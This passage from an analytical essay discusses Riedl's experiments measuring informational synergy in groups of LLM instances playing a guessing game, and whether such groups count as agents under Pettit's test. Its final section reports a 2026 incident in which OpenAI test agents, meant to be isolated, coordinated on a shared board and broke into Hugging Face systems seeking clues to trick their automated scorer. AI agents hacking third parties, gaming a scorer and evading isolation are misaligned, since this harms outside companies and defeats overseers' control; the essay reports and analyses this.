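Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the instances received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, each instance also had a character and was told to think about what the others might guess and to complement those guesses.

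He then measured synergy, which is information that the members carry together but not separately. Imagine a light that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, looking at one tells us nothing about the light, but looking at both settles the matter. One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next).

Here V is the amount by which the group's sum misses the target, Xₖ is member k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. S is positive if knowing the group's present error reduces our uncertainty about its next error by more than the sum of the reductions from knowing each member's guess alone.

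The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups won. Typical values of S, after corrections, were above zero in all three. But only about 3.5% of individual groups reached significance at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence that S is above zero comes from pooling the groups. A second measure, which tests whether two members' guesses jointly predict what both will do next, was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of the groups told to think about others.

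By this second measure, the groups told to think about others showed the least synergy. But they were the only groups in which three members' guesses together reliably predicted the group's next error, and their members differed most consistently from one another. Riedl concludes that only these groups combined different roles with a common direction. The third member of each trio added nothing to what the best pair predicted, so the groups seem to have achieved this combination through fairly simple alignment.

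These findings are sensitive to the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, the groups told to think about others were the only ones without synergy between pairs under one correction. Under a stricter correction, they were the only ones with it. His evidence about winning is also modest. Synergy and redundancy (the information that members share) predicted success only in combination. With three other models, groups won between 51% and 75% of their games, depending on the model and condition, while groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B never won more than 14%. Qwen3, one of the more capable models, sometimes reasoned endlessly about what the other players might be doing, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it started reconsidering.

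### Does synergy amount to agency?

Synergy is not enough for agency, since the light and its switches have plenty of synergy but no goals. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy and notes that simple processes of contagion produce similar structure. Synergy is also not necessary for a collective to behave as one agent. If an AI manager decides everything a company does, the manager's choices alone predict the company's.

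Synergy, like Pettit's test, concerns what members contribute jointly, but a simple majority vote has synergy and still fails his test. Suppose three members vote yes or no at random. Each vote alone gives about 0.19 bits of information about the result, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. These separate amounts add up to about 0.57 bits, but the three votes together give the full bit. The majority vote fails Pettit's test because the result still follows mechanically from the members' votes on that same question.

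In Riedl's game, the goal came from the prompt, which instructed each instance to help its group reach the target number. One could test whether the group as a whole pursued the target by changing it halfway through a game and seeing whether the group's sum followed it as a single player's guess would. This would be a version of the behavioural test, and measures of synergy might then help explain how the group succeeded.

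### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. There is a fair case that they met the behavioural criterion for a time. Many wanted to trick the automated scorer of their test, a few coordinators divided up the work, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Someone who treated them as one agent with that goal could have predicted that hundreds would turn to Hugging Face once it seemed likely to hold clues about the scorer. But they also clashed and ignored one another's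 requests to wait. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that most of the activity came from a single internal model. Instances of one model with similar tasks might behave alike without forming an agent. The behavioural test also depends on how the group would have responded in different circumstances, which we don't know. The case that the agents met Pettit's criterion is weaker, because they had no common procedure for deciding whether to attack. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Nearly all were interested in the scorer, but only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and at least one other agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Some smaller teams came closer to Pettit's criterion. In one, an agent that wanted to take over a teammate's job first announced its plan and gave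 the others time to veto it.
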